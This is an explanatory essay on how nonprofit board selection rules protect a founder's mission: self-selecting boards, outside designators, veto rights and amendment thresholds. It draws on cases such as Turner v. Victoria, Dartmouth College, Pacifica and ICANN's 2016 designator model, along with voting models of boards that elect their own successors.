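# Who chooses the trustees: self-selecting boards, outside appointment and veto rights as protection for a nonprofit's mission

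## What board selection rules are and what they guard against

A small governing board controls a nonprofit's money, hires its chief executive and decides what work it does. Board members die, resign or reach the end of their terms, and the nonprofit's founding documents set the rule for who picks their replacements. Usually the current members do, which makes the board self-perpetuating. Some founders instead let an outside body, such as a church or a university, fill seats, or let an outsider veto certain decisions. The choice matters because the rule still applies after the founder has died or left, when strangers control the nonprofit's money and name.

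Conrad Prebys, a San Diego philanthropist, died in 2016 and left what remained of his trust, after specific gifts, to a foundation that carries his name. Most of its directors had known him personally, including Debra Turner, his partner for more than sixteen years, and Laurie Victoria, who ran a company he owned and was the trustee of his trust. Prebys had cut his son out of the trust two years before he died. When the son prepared to contest this, Victoria settled with him at a cost of $15 million. Turner, the only director to oppose a settlement, sued the other four in May 2017. The board held its election that November. According to the allegations that Chief Justice Guerrero (2023) recounted for the California Supreme Court in *Turner v. Victoria*, the four defendants nominated and seconded one another, nobody nominated Turner, and she lost her seat.

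No court had yet tried those facts, and the settlement may have been prudent. But the directors were also the foundation's only members, the people with a legal right to elect the board, so nobody else had a vote. Prebys knew these directors, but in thirty years the same rule will probably have filled the board with people who never met him.

### Trusts, corporations and the missing owner

Founders of American nonprofits mostly choose between two legal forms. In a charitable trust, the founder hands property to trustees, who hold it for the purposes written in the trust document. A nonprofit corporation is a legal person that owns its own property, and its directors manage the corporation under its articles of incorporation and bylaws.

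For a founder worried about the distant future, the main difference between a trust and a corporation is how hard it is to change the purpose. Mayer (2003), in *Donor Intent*, a guide to keeping foundations on their founders' course, explains that trustees who want to depart from the trust's terms must generally petition a court, with the state attorney general as a party. A corporation's directors can generally rewrite its purposes by majority vote, though some states also require a vote of any members. When Mayer wrote, only New York required a court's approval. A founder can restrict amendments in the articles, but Mayer points out that an unscrupulous board could delete the restriction along with the purpose it protected. The board would then file the papers with the state and the federal tax authority, where officials would check little beyond the form.

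A trust is harder to change, but people can still ignore its terms, and a judge can rule on a change only if someone files a petition. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Safeguarding your intent with a charitable trust* describes trusts as generally the strongest legal protection for a donor's wishes, but acknowledges that serious violations have occurred in trusts over the past fifty years when neither trustees nor grantees objected.

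Trustees and directors owe a duty of care (to attend properly to the organisation's business) and a duty of loyalty (to keep their own interests out of it). Some scholars, including Sugin, add a duty of obedience to the stated purpose, though Sugin acknowledges that others dispute whether it is a separate duty. Directors of a business owe their duties to its shareholders, but it is unsettled to whom a nonprofit's directors owe theirs. Brown, in *The Principal Problem*, considers donors, beneficiaries, customers, the state and the purpose itself, and concludes that none of them fits and that these duties are therefore a poor way to govern nonprofits. That may go too far, since attorneys general do bring cases for breach. But when the duties are vague, more depends on who the directors are, and therefore on who chooses them.

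Shareholders can also vote directors out and inspect the books, and they have a financial reason to do so. Nobody does this work for a charity. A nonprofit may not pay out its earnings to the people who control it, a rule that *The economics of nonprofit organizations* (Hansmann, 2010) calls the nondistribution constraint. Nobody can therefore hold both control and the right to profit, so the organisation in effect has no owner. Ten charity regulators conclude in *Charitable Oversight* (Atkins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) that board members therefore have no financial incentive to oversee closely.

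*Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* takes a more hopeful view, arguing that a shared purpose can replace some of the monitoring that shareholders provide. Its examples of thriving businesses under nonprofit or charitable control include the Danish brewer Carlsberg and the AI company Anthropic. But the success it describes consists of profit, product quality, working conditions and survival, and a foundation could own an excellent brewery for a century while its trustees lost interest in how the founder wanted the dividends used.

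### Five powers, and a small music school

Control over a board consists of five powers: to appoint its members, to remove them, to veto their decisions, to amend the governing documents, and to sue when someone betrays the purpose. Founders have divided these powers since colonial times. *A History of Nonprofit Boards in the United States* (Hall, 2003) describes how Harvard's 1650 charter let the president and fellows run the college and choose their own successors, while a separate board of overseers could only veto the fellows' decisions and step in when they deadlocked. The ministers who founded Yale in 1701 gave control to a single self-perpetuating board.

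The Harbour Street Music School, an invented nonprofit corporation, illustrates the effect of each power. Its stated purpose is to give free instrumental lessons to children whose families cannot pay. Edith Lowe dies and leaves it a building and $6 million. The school's five directors fill their own vacancies, can remove one another and can amend the articles by majority vote. They like chamber music, and they fill empty seats with friends who like it too. The school starts a concert series. Nobody steals anything, and no director proposes giving up on the children, but fifteen years later the concerts take most of the budget and the number of children in lessons has fallen from 200 to 40.

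If Lowe's articles instead let the local school district fill two of the five seats, the district would be a designator, an outside body with a legal right to appoint directors. Two people who know about the waiting list for lessons would then read the accounts and argue at meetings, but the other three directors would outvote them. With three seats the district would win those votes, but a district short of money might then use Lowe's endowment to pay for music teaching that it previously funded itself.

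An appointee's loyalty to the body that chose her depends partly on whether that body can remove her. Suppose one of the district's directors becomes more loyal to her colleagues and their concerts than to the district. Unless the district can recall her, it must wait for her term to end before replacing her. A board majority can also use the power of removal against dissenters. Thomas Clap, Yale's president in the 1750s, presumably thought he was protecting the college's mission when he persuaded most of his board to examine its members for religious orthodoxy and expel any who failed. Joseph Noyes, one of his targets, replied that only a failure of duty could justify removal, and that voting against the majority was not a failure of duty.

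A veto lets its holder block certain board decisions. Lowe might have given her niece a reserved power, so that the board could not sell the building or change the purpose without the niece's consent. (In a trust, someone who holds such a veto but is not a trustee is called a protector.) If the directors wanted to sell the building to pay for a recital hall, the niece could prevent the sale, but she could not make them hire a violin teacher. The shift from lessons to concerts happened through fifteen annual budgets, none of which needed her consent.

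All of these protections depend on who can amend the articles. If three directors can do it, they can abolish the district's seats and the niece's veto at a single meeting. Mayer's sample clauses for a board with outside appointees therefore require the votes of two-thirds of the directors then in office. On a board of five that means four votes, so the district's two directors can block any change by voting together. But if one of the district's seats falls vacant, only four directors are in office and two-thirds rounds up to three, so the other three directors can rewrite everything before the district finds a replacement. It would be safer to count all the seats, filled or empty, or to require the district's own consent. Several states expressly let articles require a third party's approval for amendments.

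The last power is the right to sue. For breach of a charitable trust, California's statute gives this right to the corporation itself, a member suing in its name, any officer or director, anyone with a property or contractual interest in the assets, and the attorney general or a person the attorney general authorises. A district appointee on the music school's board could therefore sue even after losing every vote. The lower courts dismissed Turner's case because she was no longer a director, but the California Supreme Court reversed them in 2023, reasoning that otherwise directors accused of wrongdoing could end a lawsuit by declining to re-elect the person who brought it. *Agency Costs and the Oversight of Charitable Organizations* proposes that founders hire independent monitors under a contract that lets the monitors sue the board.

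### The attorney general and the donor

When no insider sues to protect a charity, the job falls to the state attorney general. American attorneys general inherited this role from the Crown's senior lawyer in England, who defended charities because a charitable trust usually has no identifiable beneficiaries who could complain for themselves. According to a draft of the American Law Institute's Restatement on charities, a respected but non-binding summary of the law excerpted in The ALI Adviser, the attorney general may investigate, issue subpoenas and ask a court to protect charitable assets, whatever the charity's legal form. The draft also states that the attorney general may not take over decisions that belong to the board, such as appointing new trustees. Public supervision is therefore aimed at breaches of duty, and the ordinary choice of successors stays with whoever the founding documents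 name.

State oversight of charities is also short of staff. Tierney's *More Resources Needed for State Charities Oversight* (2016) reports a survey in which more than half of the responding jurisdictions had fewer than three full-time-equivalent staff for charity work. The research dates from 2013 and 2014, but Atkins and colleagues wrote in 2025 that state resources remain largely static, while more than 300,000 new charities gained tax exemption between 2020 and 2023. California alone has more than 110,000 registered charities with over $850 billion in assets, and its attorney general told the court in Turner's case that he could not police them by himself. An attorney general in that position will pursue embezzlement and hospital sales before he investigates a music school that has drifted from teaching toward concerts.

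Courts have mostly kept donors from filling the gap. Under the traditional rule, a donor who has completed a gift cannot sue to enforce its terms unless the gift expressly reserved that right. CALI's *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts*, a casebook chapter, reprints two decisions that show how firmly judges apply this rule. When Yale planned to demolish large parts of a divinity quadrangle built with John Sterling's bequest, a Connecticut court ruled that Sterling's heir, the alumni donors and the students could not sue. In Missouri, two executors gave a charity $4.2 million for advertising campaigns in specified places and later complained that nearly half the money spent had gone on administration. The state had by then passed a law that let the founder of a charitable trust sue, but the court dismissed the case because this gift had gone to a corporation.

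Legislatures have begun to loosen the rule. Faegre Drinker's *Montana Allows Donor Standing for Endowment Violations* (2025) lists Montana as the fifth state to let donors sue over a written endowment agreement, after Iowa, Kansas, Georgia and Kentucky. Kentucky's law gives donors four years from discovery of a breach to sue, does not require the agreement to reserve that right, and rules out money damages. These laws help donors who attached conditions to an endowment, but they do much less for a founder who objects to the kind of people who now sit on the board.

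### Drift, capture and adaptation

Harbour Street is a case of mission drift, a gradual movement away from the stated purpose that no one planned as a takeover. Capture occurs when a group controls a board and uses it for ends other than the stated purpose. Harbour Street would have been captured if three partners in a concert-promotion business had joined the board one after another and then rented the building to themselves at half price, even if every election had followed the bylaws.

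Legitimate adaptation is a change that serves the founder's purpose in new circumstances and is made openly by people with the authority to make it. Trust law has a formal version called cy pres, from the French for "as near as possible". If the specific purpose becomes impossible, impracticable or illegal, and the founder had a more general charitable intention, a court can redirect the property to a purpose close to the original. Courts differ in how strictly they apply cy pres, even within one state.

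Adaptation and drift can look identical from outside. Suppose the school district starts giving every child free lessons, and the music school responds by cutting its own teaching and lending out instruments instead. Enrolment falls from 200 to 40, as it did in the years of the concerts, so an observer with only the annual figures could not tell adaptation from drift. The difference lies in the reasons for the change, but directors who have drifted will usually have reasons to offer too. The YMCA moved over the decades from Christian evangelism towards general service. Mayer treats this as drift, which it would be for a donor who cared about evangelism, but someone who cared more about the services could call it adaptation.

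Nobody can measure how far a board has moved from its founder's intention unless the founder recorded it. Critics have long accused the Ford Foundation of funding work that Henry Ford would have hated, but lawyers who searched the family and company papers did not find a single sentence by him about his philanthropy.

There are four tests for any selection rule. Does it slow drift enough for someone to notice the concerts in year three and act? Does it resist capture by a patient group that follows every procedure? Does it allow needed change, such as lending instruments once free lessons are everywhere? And does it still protect the mission if the people or bodies the founder trusted to watch the board change their own views? A rule that relied on YMCAs to keep a foundation evangelical would have failed the last test, because the YMCAs themselves became less evangelical.

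A rule that does well on one test can do badly on another. The niece's veto protects well against capture while she is alert and honest, but it does little about drift, and if she dislikes instrument lending she can block a sensible change for decades. When she dies, the veto either ends or passes to someone else, and if it passes on, Lowe's articles also need a rule for choosing that person.

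## Boards that choose their own successors

Harvard's 1650 charter let the corporation choose a replacement for any officer who died or left. Hall explains that the drafters spelled this out because older custom would have let a man pass on his position in his will. More recent self-selecting boards include the one that controlled OpenAI in 2023 and the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, a for-profit ice-cream maker.

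### From vacancy to vote

When a director leaves a self-selecting board, a nominating committee of two or three directors usually looks for a successor. The committee decides what the board lacks, perhaps an accountant, and collects names from colleagues, donors and the chief executive. It meets the most promising candidates and recommends one, and then the full board votes. Under the Model Nonprofit Corporation Act, a template that many states have adapted, a majority of the remaining directors can fill the seat even if too few remain for a quorum, unless the articles or bylaws provide otherwise.

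The board's vote is often the least important step in choosing a new director. When the nominating committee proposes one name for one seat, the board can only accept it or embarrass the committee by rejecting it, so a committee of two directors may in practice make a choice that formally needs a majority.

The chief executive can strongly influence whom a self-selecting board chooses. The head of a music school, for example, has met more donors, teachers and parents than any volunteer director, so she suggests many of the candidates and may be the first person to describe the school to them. But the board sets her pay and can dismiss her, which gives her a reason to suggest people who would find it awkward to use those powers. She can also narrow the choice without meaning to. If she loves the school's concert series, she will meet most of her candidates at concerts.

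The same directors also decide whether a colleague gets another term, which is how Debra Turner lost her seat at the Prebys Foundation.

### Dartmouth's twelve trustees

Self-selecting boards owe much of their protection from legislators to a dispute at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. Under the college's royal charter of 1769, twelve trustees governed it and filled their own vacancies. In 1815 they dismissed the president, John Wheelock, whose father had founded the college, and state politicians took up the dispute. The next year the legislature renamed the college Dartmouth University, enlarged the board to twenty-one, let the governor and his council appoint the new trustees, and created a board of overseers that could veto the trustees' decisions. No trustee lost his seat, but the nine appointees would have needed only two allies among the existing twelve to form a majority.

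The old trustees of Dartmouth College sued William Woodward, its former secretary and treasurer, who had sided with the state and kept the college's records and seal. The New Hampshire court ruled against them because it regarded the college as a public corporation that the legislature could reorganise. The US Supreme Court reversed in *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819). Chief Justice John Marshall held that the college was a private charity and that its charter was a contract, which the Constitution forbids states to impair by law. Donors had given their property on the understanding that trustees selected under the charter would manage it. The donors were dead, so the corporation stood in their place to defend that bargain.

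Justice Joseph Story pointed out in a separate opinion that a state could reserve the right to amend a charter when granting it, and many states later did so. The decision also restrains only the state, and a board that has lost interest in its purpose can invoke it against a legislature just as a faithful board can.

Yale had earlier agreed to add eight Connecticut state officials to its board in return for a grant, but the ten trustees who chose their own successors kept their majority. Hall reports that the officials seldom attended.

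### The first board

When a board selects its own successors, the founder chooses only the first directors. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Governance*, a chapter of advice for donors, therefore treats choosing the first board as the most important decision for a donor who wants her intentions followed. It recommends putting honesty and humility ahead of professional skill, since an expert on schools might talk the other directors into a policy the donor would have hated. Relatives and business partners can also sway a board in this way. The chapter advises the donor to make grants alongside her first directors for years, so that they learn her reasons as well as her rules, and to include some people from a younger generation.

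A founder should write down what to look for in later directors. Bill Daniels, who founded the Daniels Fund in Denver, left a list of friends to call when the board needed new members, but a founder's friends age along with the founder. Linda Childears, the fund's president, said a list of qualities would have been more useful.

The Daniels Fund also shows what a well-chosen first board can do. Daniels did not name veterans' causes in his mission, but he was a veteran, and directors who had known him were sure he would have wanted to help. They funded work with veterans who were homeless, disadvantaged or addicted, which kept the grants within areas he had favoured. This looks like legitimate adaptation by people in a position to judge what he would have wanted. A director who joins in 2060 may be just as sure, but will be guessing, because they will not have known him.

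Philanthropy Roundtable supports its advice with the experience of people who run foundations, and does not compare boards that followed it with boards that did not. One of them, Kim Dennis of the Searle Freedom Trust, says no structure or mission statement can make the wrong people follow a donor's intent. Her own trust still has a good deal of structure. One group manages the investments, four advisers whom Daniel Searle picked decide on grants, and his descendants can overturn a grant if they are unanimous.

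### Electing future electors

Even a director who shares the founder's aims may choose a successor who does not, or one who then makes bad choices. Economists have studied this problem in clubs whose members vote on new members.

In *Voting for Voters*, Barberà, Maschler and Shalev start with a simplified club. It lasts for a known number of periods, nobody leaves, everyone knows everyone else's preferences, and one member's vote is enough to admit a candidate. Members care only about who else is in the club. In the simplest version, a member gains 1 point for each period with a friend and loses slightly more than 1 for each period with an enemy.

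If the club holds only one election, members vote for their friends. With two elections, they may delay admitting a friend who would then vote in someone they dislike. Suppose two founders both like Carla, Carla likes Dev, and neither founder can stand Dev. If they admit Carla at the first election, they gain 2 points from her company over two periods, but lose slightly more than 1 when she brings in Dev at the second election. If they wait until the second election to admit her, they gain 1 point and Carla has no chance to admit anyone. So they wait.

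In the model, a founder can even gain by admitting an enemy. In one example with four periods, a founder has five friends. Each friend wants to admit an acquaintance, each acquaintance wants to admit Dora, and Dora wants to admit Ed. Otherwise everyone dislikes everyone else. If the founder admits only his friends, they admit their acquaintances at the next election. They can do this safely because the acquaintances will keep Dora out until the last period, fearing that she would admit Ed. If the founder admits Ed at the start, the acquaintances no longer have a reason to keep Dora waiting, so the friends, who dislike Dora, keep the acquaintances out until the last period. Leaving aside the small extra penalty for enemies, the founder ends with 11 points instead of 4.

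Few boards resemble this club, since directors leave, most appointments need a majority, and nobody can forecast other people's votes so precisely. But directors of real boards can have the same reason to hesitate over a candidate. Harbour Street's directors might sensibly turn down an excellent accountant who believes in free lessons but whose friends are all chamber musicians. Barberà and colleagues also show that the difficulty disappears if a friend's friends are always one's own friends too. A founder could therefore ask each candidate whom she would nominate next. The closest interview question Philanthropy Roundtable suggests is what qualities make a great board member.

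*Dynamic voting in clubs* (Roberts 2015, first circulated in 1999) uses majority voting instead. People enter the club in a fixed order of seniority, so members vote only on its size, and junior members favour a larger club than senior members do. Roberts proves that the majority always chooses what the median member (the one in the middle of the seniority order) would choose, and that the club either only grows or only shrinks until its size settles.

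The club may settle at a size that the median member dislikes. Suppose he would prefer one member fewer, and his yearly loss is the square of the difference between the club's size and his ideal. If the club stays as it is, he loses 1 point a year. If he votes to remove the most junior member, he loses nothing this year, but the median position passes to someone more senior, who will cut two more members next year. The club will then be two members smaller than he wants, and he will lose 4 points every year. He therefore votes to keep the current size unless he values next year at less than a quarter of this year.

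Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin extended this reasoning in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012) to any set of arrangements that determine who may choose the next one. They prove that stable arrangements exist if people are patient and their preferences do not form cycles. An arrangement lasts if no group with the power to change it prefers another arrangement that would itself last. A majority may therefore like a reform and still vote it down, because the reform would give power to people who would go further. This could protect a founder's rules from directors who would otherwise tinker with them, but it can equally protect a captured board, since stability in these models does not depend on the original purpose.

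### Slow loss and sudden loss

A rough calculation shows how small losses add up, though it is the author's own illustration, not an estimate from data. Suppose a board loses a fraction *d* of its fidelity to the founder's purpose each time its membership is completely replaced. After *k* replacements, the share left is (1 − *d*)^*k*. If directors serve for nine years each, the board replaces itself completely every nine years. Fidelity then falls below half after about 122 years at *d* = 5%, and after about 38 years at *d* = 15%. After 90 years, 60% would remain at the lower rate and 20% at the higher one. Careful choice of successors therefore matters a lot, even if it never becomes perfect.

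Majority voting can make the loss of fidelity abrupt, whereas the formula assumes a steady rate. Suppose three of Harbour Street's directors put lessons first and two prefer concerts, and each departing director votes on her successor before she leaves. While the three agree, they can fill every seat with others who put lessons first. Then one of them changes her mind after a successful concert season. The concert side now has three votes, so it keeps its own seats and takes the other two as those directors' terms end, which takes at most nine years if terms last nine years. None of these elections need look like a takeover. The best hope for the supporters of lessons is that one of the new majority dies or resigns without voting on a successor, which would leave the board tied.

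Whether a majority behaves like this depends on what it stands to lose. *A Theory of Organizational Dynamics*, a working paper by Cai and Feng, models a fixed-size club in which one member retires each period. Candidates differ in ability, which every member values, and belong to one of two camps. The majority camp divides a fixed pot, such as research funds or prestigious posts. When the pot is large relative to the value of finding able people, a club of three reaches what Cai and Feng call a glass ceiling. Two members from one camp reject every candidate from the other, however able, and the camp that starts in power stays there forever. When one camp holds all three seats, it discriminates less, because admitting a single outsider would not end its majority.

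Cai and Feng expect the idea to apply to nonprofit boards too. A charity's directors cannot pay themselves its surplus, so the stakes would be influence over programmes and some prestige. This suggests a narrowly divided board with a large budget is the most likely to reject good candidates for being on the wrong side.

A board can drift without organised camps. *Dynamics of Evolving Social Groups* (Alon, Feldman and colleagues, 2016) models each committee member as a point on a line and assumes that members vote for the candidate closer to their own view. Suppose Harbour Street's board has grown to six, and the directors want to spend 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% of the budget on concerts. The 5% director comes up for re-election against a challenger who favours 35%. The 25% and 30% directors are closer to the challenger. The 20% director is equally far from both, which the model counts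 as a vote for the challenger, so the challenger wins with three of the other five votes. Next, the 10% director faces a challenger who favours 40%. After six such elections, with every director voting honestly, the board's members want to spend between 35% and 60%.

Alon and colleagues prove that under this bare-majority rule, a committee whose members start with different views can drift any distance from where it began. Requiring even one more vote for a challenger limits the drift, and higher thresholds limit it further. If the vote must be unanimous, a new member's views can fall outside the original range by at most the width of that range. These are worst cases, in which an adversary picks both the seat and the challenger. A real board would rarely face such a sequence by chance, but it might if someone who wanted to shift its views ran the nominating committee.

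The obvious remedy is to require more than a bare majority for every appointment. In the published version of *A Theory of Organizational Dynamics*, Cai, Feng and Weng (2018) find that unanimity serves a three-member organisation's long-term welfare better than majority voting. They were more guarded in the working paper, because when the camps have a lot to fight over, each can veto the other's candidates for a long time, and the organisation may do worse than under majority rule. A high threshold is also risky for a board that keeps adding seats. In Alon and colleagues' model of growing groups, unanimity eventually admits only people near the two extremes, because members all agree on one of two candidates only when both candidates stand far to the same side. For a board of fixed size, a threshold of two-thirds or three-quarters, with some rule for breaking a deadlock, seems a reasonable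 compromise.

### Pacifica's experiment

The Pacifica Foundation, which pacifists founded in California in 1946, owns five listener-supported radio stations. Until 1999 each station's local advisory board sent representatives to the national board. That February the national board changed the bylaws so that it alone would choose its members. Its leaders argued that federal funding rules barred the same people from sitting on both advisory and governing boards. Many listeners and staff regarded the change as a takeover, and they grew more alarmed that summer when a director's e-mail about selling a station became public. Management locked the staff out of KPFA, the Berkeley station, and thousands of people marched in protest.

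Listeners, advisory board members and dissenting directors filed separate lawsuits. A settlement in December 2001 put an interim board in charge, and that board adopted new bylaws in 2003. Listeners and staff now elect local station boards, which choose most of the national directors.

Pacifica's directors needed only to amend the bylaws to end outside representation. The change failed because thousands of angry listeners, whose money supported Pacifica, opposed it, and because people who had recently had a say in choosing the board could sue over losing it. The children on Harbour Street's waiting list could not mount this kind of opposition.

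Elections also brought problems. Factions have fought over Pacifica's elected boards for years, and the foundation has at times been close to insolvency. With a self-selecting board, Pacifica might have avoided some of those fights, but it might also have lost a station.

### For and against self-selection

The case for self-selection is that outsiders cannot easily take over the board. A rival group cannot sign up a thousand new members and win the next election, as it could at a nonprofit whose members elect the board. A church or university that changes its views cannot appoint directors to impose them. After *Dartmouth*, a hostile legislature needs a reserved power or some other lawful way to change the board. Anyone who wants control must persuade the sitting directors to admit allies one at a time, which may take years and gives the directors many chances to notice. If the directors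 chose well at the start and keep choosing well, this is very good protection, and the founder doesn't have to predict which outside bodies will still deserve her trust in fifty years.

The case against self-selecting boards is that hardly any outsider can correct them. Term limits would create vacancies more often, but the board would still choose who fills them. The state attorney general can pursue a breach of duty but has no general power to pick better directors. New York's Board of Regents is a rare exception, because it supervises the state's universities and can remove their trustees. It ousted the board of Adelphi University, a private college on Long Island, over alleged mismanagement of its assets, and Hall notes that it applied a more demanding standard than the attorney general would have used. Misuse of money leaves records that an investigator can follow, but a board that has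 come to prefer concerts to lessons may keep perfect accounts, and directors who share that preference will choose its new members.

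## Seats appointed by outside bodies

A founder who doubts that her board will keep choosing good trustees can let an outsider appoint some of them. Most charities have self-perpetuating boards instead (70% in a 2015 survey cited in Klimon's *Beyond the Board*). Outside appointment can take different legal forms, which California's nonprofit law sets out in more detail than most such laws do.

### Designators, office-holders and voters

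Section 5220 of the California Corporations Code allows a charity's articles or bylaws to let a "specified designator", which can be a person or an organisation, fill any or all of the board's seats. According to the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 5220*, the designator chooses those directors and nobody votes on them. If the Harbour Street Music School's bylaws made the local school district a designator for two seats, the district could appoint anyone it liked, but it would gain no say over mergers, budgets or the sale of the building.

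The bylaws can also attach a seat to a job, so that whoever is superintendent of schools sits on the music school's board ex officio. When the superintendent leaves her job, her successor takes the seat automatically. The main advantage is that nobody has to remember to appoint anyone. But running the schools may leave her little time for a charity. The Connecticut officials who held seats at Yale seldom came to meetings. The Smithsonian Institution's regents include the vice president, the chief justice and six members of Congress. Aprill and Horwitz (2025), in *Fiduciaries, Constituencies, and the Duty of Loyalty in Modern Nonprofits*, recount that an independent commission thought it implausible that such people could oversee the institution properly. In 2007 the commission recommended a smaller governing board, but the regents did not adopt the proposal.

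Finally, members can elect directors. In California, anyone the governing documents allow to vote for directors, except as a designator, becomes a member by law and gains other rights along with the vote. *Questions from Samantha Eisner* (2015), a memorandum by the law firms Sidley Austin and Adler & Colvin for ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, lists these rights. Members must approve changes to the articles, mergers and the sale of substantially all the assets. They can also sue in the corporation's name and vote to dissolve it. The governing documents cannot take these rights away, though they can require a larger vote to use them. A founder who only wanted the school district to pick two directors could therefore give it much more power than she intended by describing its choice as a vote.

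### Removal, silence and disappearance

A designator can normally remove its director at any time without giving a reason, unless the articles or bylaws provided otherwise when it appointed her. Under Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 5222*, the other directors need the designator's written consent to remove her without cause. If an outsider had controlled Debra Turner's seat at the Prebys Foundation, her colleagues could not have ended her time on the board by declining to re-elect her. The board can still remove a designated director for a few causes, such as a felony conviction or too many missed meetings, and a court can remove one for fraud or serious abuse of authority.

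Drafting mistakes can eliminate a seat. Suppose Lowe's bylaws let her lawyer appoint one named friend to the board but don't provide for anyone else. If the lawyer later removes the friend, California law treats the whole provision as repealed, so there is no longer a seat for the lawyer to fill.

The board may also be able to repeal the provision that lets an outside body appoint directors. In a California charity without members, the directors can amend the bylaws alone unless the governing documents require someone else's consent. In Montana, an amendment that deletes a designation also removes the director who holds the seat (Montana Legislature, *Removal of designated or appointed directors*, 2025).

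Designators can also fail by not appointing anyone. *Nonprofit and Consumer Cooperative Cleanup* (Runquist 2008), a proposal from a committee of California lawyers, described organisations that had merged, dissolved or lost interest, and individuals too ill to respond. Staff turnover at an appointing institution "all too frequently" meant that a charity's request for a new director got no answer. Enough empty seats could stop a board from doing business. The committee proposed that when a designator failed in these ways, the right to appoint should pass to the members or, if there were none, to the directors.

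California's legislature took up the problem in *AB 1233* (2009). Under current law, a designator's right ends by default if the designator dies or ceases to exist, or if it held the right through an office that no longer exists. Section 5220 does not end the right of a designator that fails to reply, so the seat can stay empty until the designator responds or someone changes the bylaws.

A designator can more easily lose its right to approve bylaw changes. Suppose Harbour Street's bylaws require the school district's written approval for any amendment to its seats. Under Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 5150*, the board can send the district a copy of its proposal and set a reply period of at least ten days, starting at least twenty days after the notice. If the district doesn't reply in that period, the board no longer needs its approval. If the letter arrived on 1 July while the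 district's office was empty, the district could lose its veto by 31 July. Its two directors would presumably warn it, but a district that doesn't read its mail may also have left those seats vacant. The rule applies only if the bylaws do not provide otherwise, so Lowe's lawyer could prevent this by adding one sentence to them.

### An appointee's divided loyalty

If the school district wants Harbour Street to pay for the district's own music classes, the district's two appointees may think it has a good case, and they may be district employees. But as directors they must vote for what they reasonably believe best serves the music school's purpose. Aprill and Horwitz conclude that every director has the same duty, however she reached the board. A student trustee therefore fails in her role if she votes simply as the students' delegate, but she can tell the other trustees how a decision would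 affect students and argue that the university's purpose requires them to care about those effects.

A founder gives an outsider seats because she wants its view on the board, and the rule makes sense as a limit on how that view can count. The district's appointees can say that the waiting list for free lessons has doubled and that the concerts should shrink, because that argument concerns the school's own purpose. They cannot move Lowe's money into the district's budget on the grounds that the district needs it.

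This is hard to enforce. Aprill and Horwitz point out that compliance depends mainly on appointees and the people who appoint them, and that attorneys general mostly pursue self-dealing. An appointee who votes against the district to protect the music school may lose her seat the next day, because the district can remove her without cause. A founder could let the district remove its directors only for cause, but then the district could not remove an appointee who had come to favor the concerts. Letting an appointer remove its directors freely is safer if its interests seldom conflict with the charity's.

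A body that appoints trustees may itself owe duties to the charity if it has enough control. In 2010 a federal court in Rhode Island found that Lifespan, a health-care system, owed fiduciary duties to a hospital that it controlled through the hospital's sole voting member. The hospital's minority of seats on the boards above it had not been enough to protect it.

### ICANN chooses a designator

In 2015, ICANN had to decide how much power to give the outside body that appoints its directors. The US government had overseen part of ICANN's work under a contract, but announced in March 2014 that it intended to give up that role. People who relied on ICANN worried that nobody would then be able to correct its board. A working group called CCWG-Accountability set out to give that power to the groups that already took part in ICANN's decisions. These groups represent internet address registries,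 managers of country-code domains such as .uk, the generic-domain industry and its users, individual internet users, and governments.

The working group first proposed making each of these groups a legal member, but commenters doubted that all of them could take part, partly because some were not legal persons. Its next plan combined the groups into a single body that would be ICANN's only member. The main alternative was to make that body ICANN's only designator.

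ICANN's working group asked lawyers to compare the two. Their findings appear in ICANN's *Summary Comparison of Enforcement Mechanisms* (2015) and its longer *Comparison of Enforcement Mechanisms* (2015). The table below combines these findings with the rights that Sidley Austin and Adler & Colvin listed for members.

| Power | Single designator | Single member |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint and remove directors, one at a time or all together | Yes, by statute | Yes, by statute |
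| Reject budgets and strategic plans | Up to twice, but the board makes the final decision | Up to twice; after two rejections, ICANN runs on the previous year's budget |
| Approve changes to the articles and the most important ("fundamental") bylaws | Yes, if the bylaws grant it | Yes, and it can also change bylaws on its own initiative |
| Veto changes to other bylaws | Yes, if the bylaws grant it | Yes, and it can also change bylaws on its own initiative |
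| Challenge decisions on who runs the internet's central registries | Can make the board consult again | Can override the board |
| Inspect accounts and minutes | Only if the bylaws grant it | Yes, by statute |
| Dissolve the corporation | No | Yes, by statute |

The largest practical difference between a member and a designator was over money and strategy. The law lets a charity's members reserve some decisions for themselves, so a member could block ICANN's budget even if the directors thought their duties required them to pass it. A designator could object, force a consultation and finally dismiss the directors, but it could not make the decision for them. The lawyers' two papers, dated one day apart, differ on whether a designator could enforce its right to approve fundamental bylaws. The longer comparison treats an arbitrator's decision on this as binding, while the summary calls it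 "likely not binding".

The working group chose the designator. On 22 October 2015, its co-chairs announced broad agreement on the change at a meeting in Dublin, in a statement reprinted by Domain Mondo (2015), a blog about internet domains. CCWG-Accountability (2015) published the formal proposal on 30 November. The main reason it gave was that a member would receive all its statutory rights together. Commenters feared that nobody could adequately restrain the right to dissolve ICANN, and that other rights might have unforeseen consequences. A designator's only statutory powers were to appoint and remove directors, and the bylaws could add others one by one.

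The designator model also required less change. Adler & Colvin and Sidley Austin advised in *Current Corporate Status of ICANN under California Law* (2015) that ICANN's groups already had rights to select directors in line with those of designators. Six days before that advice, on 5 October, ICANN's board chair, Steve Crocker, wrote that the board's concerns about a single member applied to a designator too, according to Domain Mondo.

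Some critics thought the working group had conceded too much. The Heritage Foundation's *Comment on the CCWG-Accountability Draft Proposal on Work Stream 1 Recommendations* strongly preferred membership. The ICANN Business Constituency, which speaks for business users, accepted a designator but argued that the power to dismiss directors would mean little unless the community could see what the board was deciding. It asked for the same right to inspect documents that a member would have. The working group largely agreed, and CCWG-Accountability's *Annex 01* (2016) gave each participating group the right to inspect accounts and board minutes. It also let any three groups trigger an independent audit if they suspected fraud or gross mismanagement.

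ICANN's new bylaws took effect on 1 October 2016 and named the single designator the Empowered Community. *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* provides for sixteen voting directors, including the president, who sits ex officio. The Empowered Community formally appoints the other fifteen, but it must accept the people whom a nominating committee and the individual groups put forward. It must also consent "without deliberation" if the board validly votes to remove a director without cause. California law lets designators protect their directors by withholding that consent, but ICANN's bylaws leave the decision to the board.

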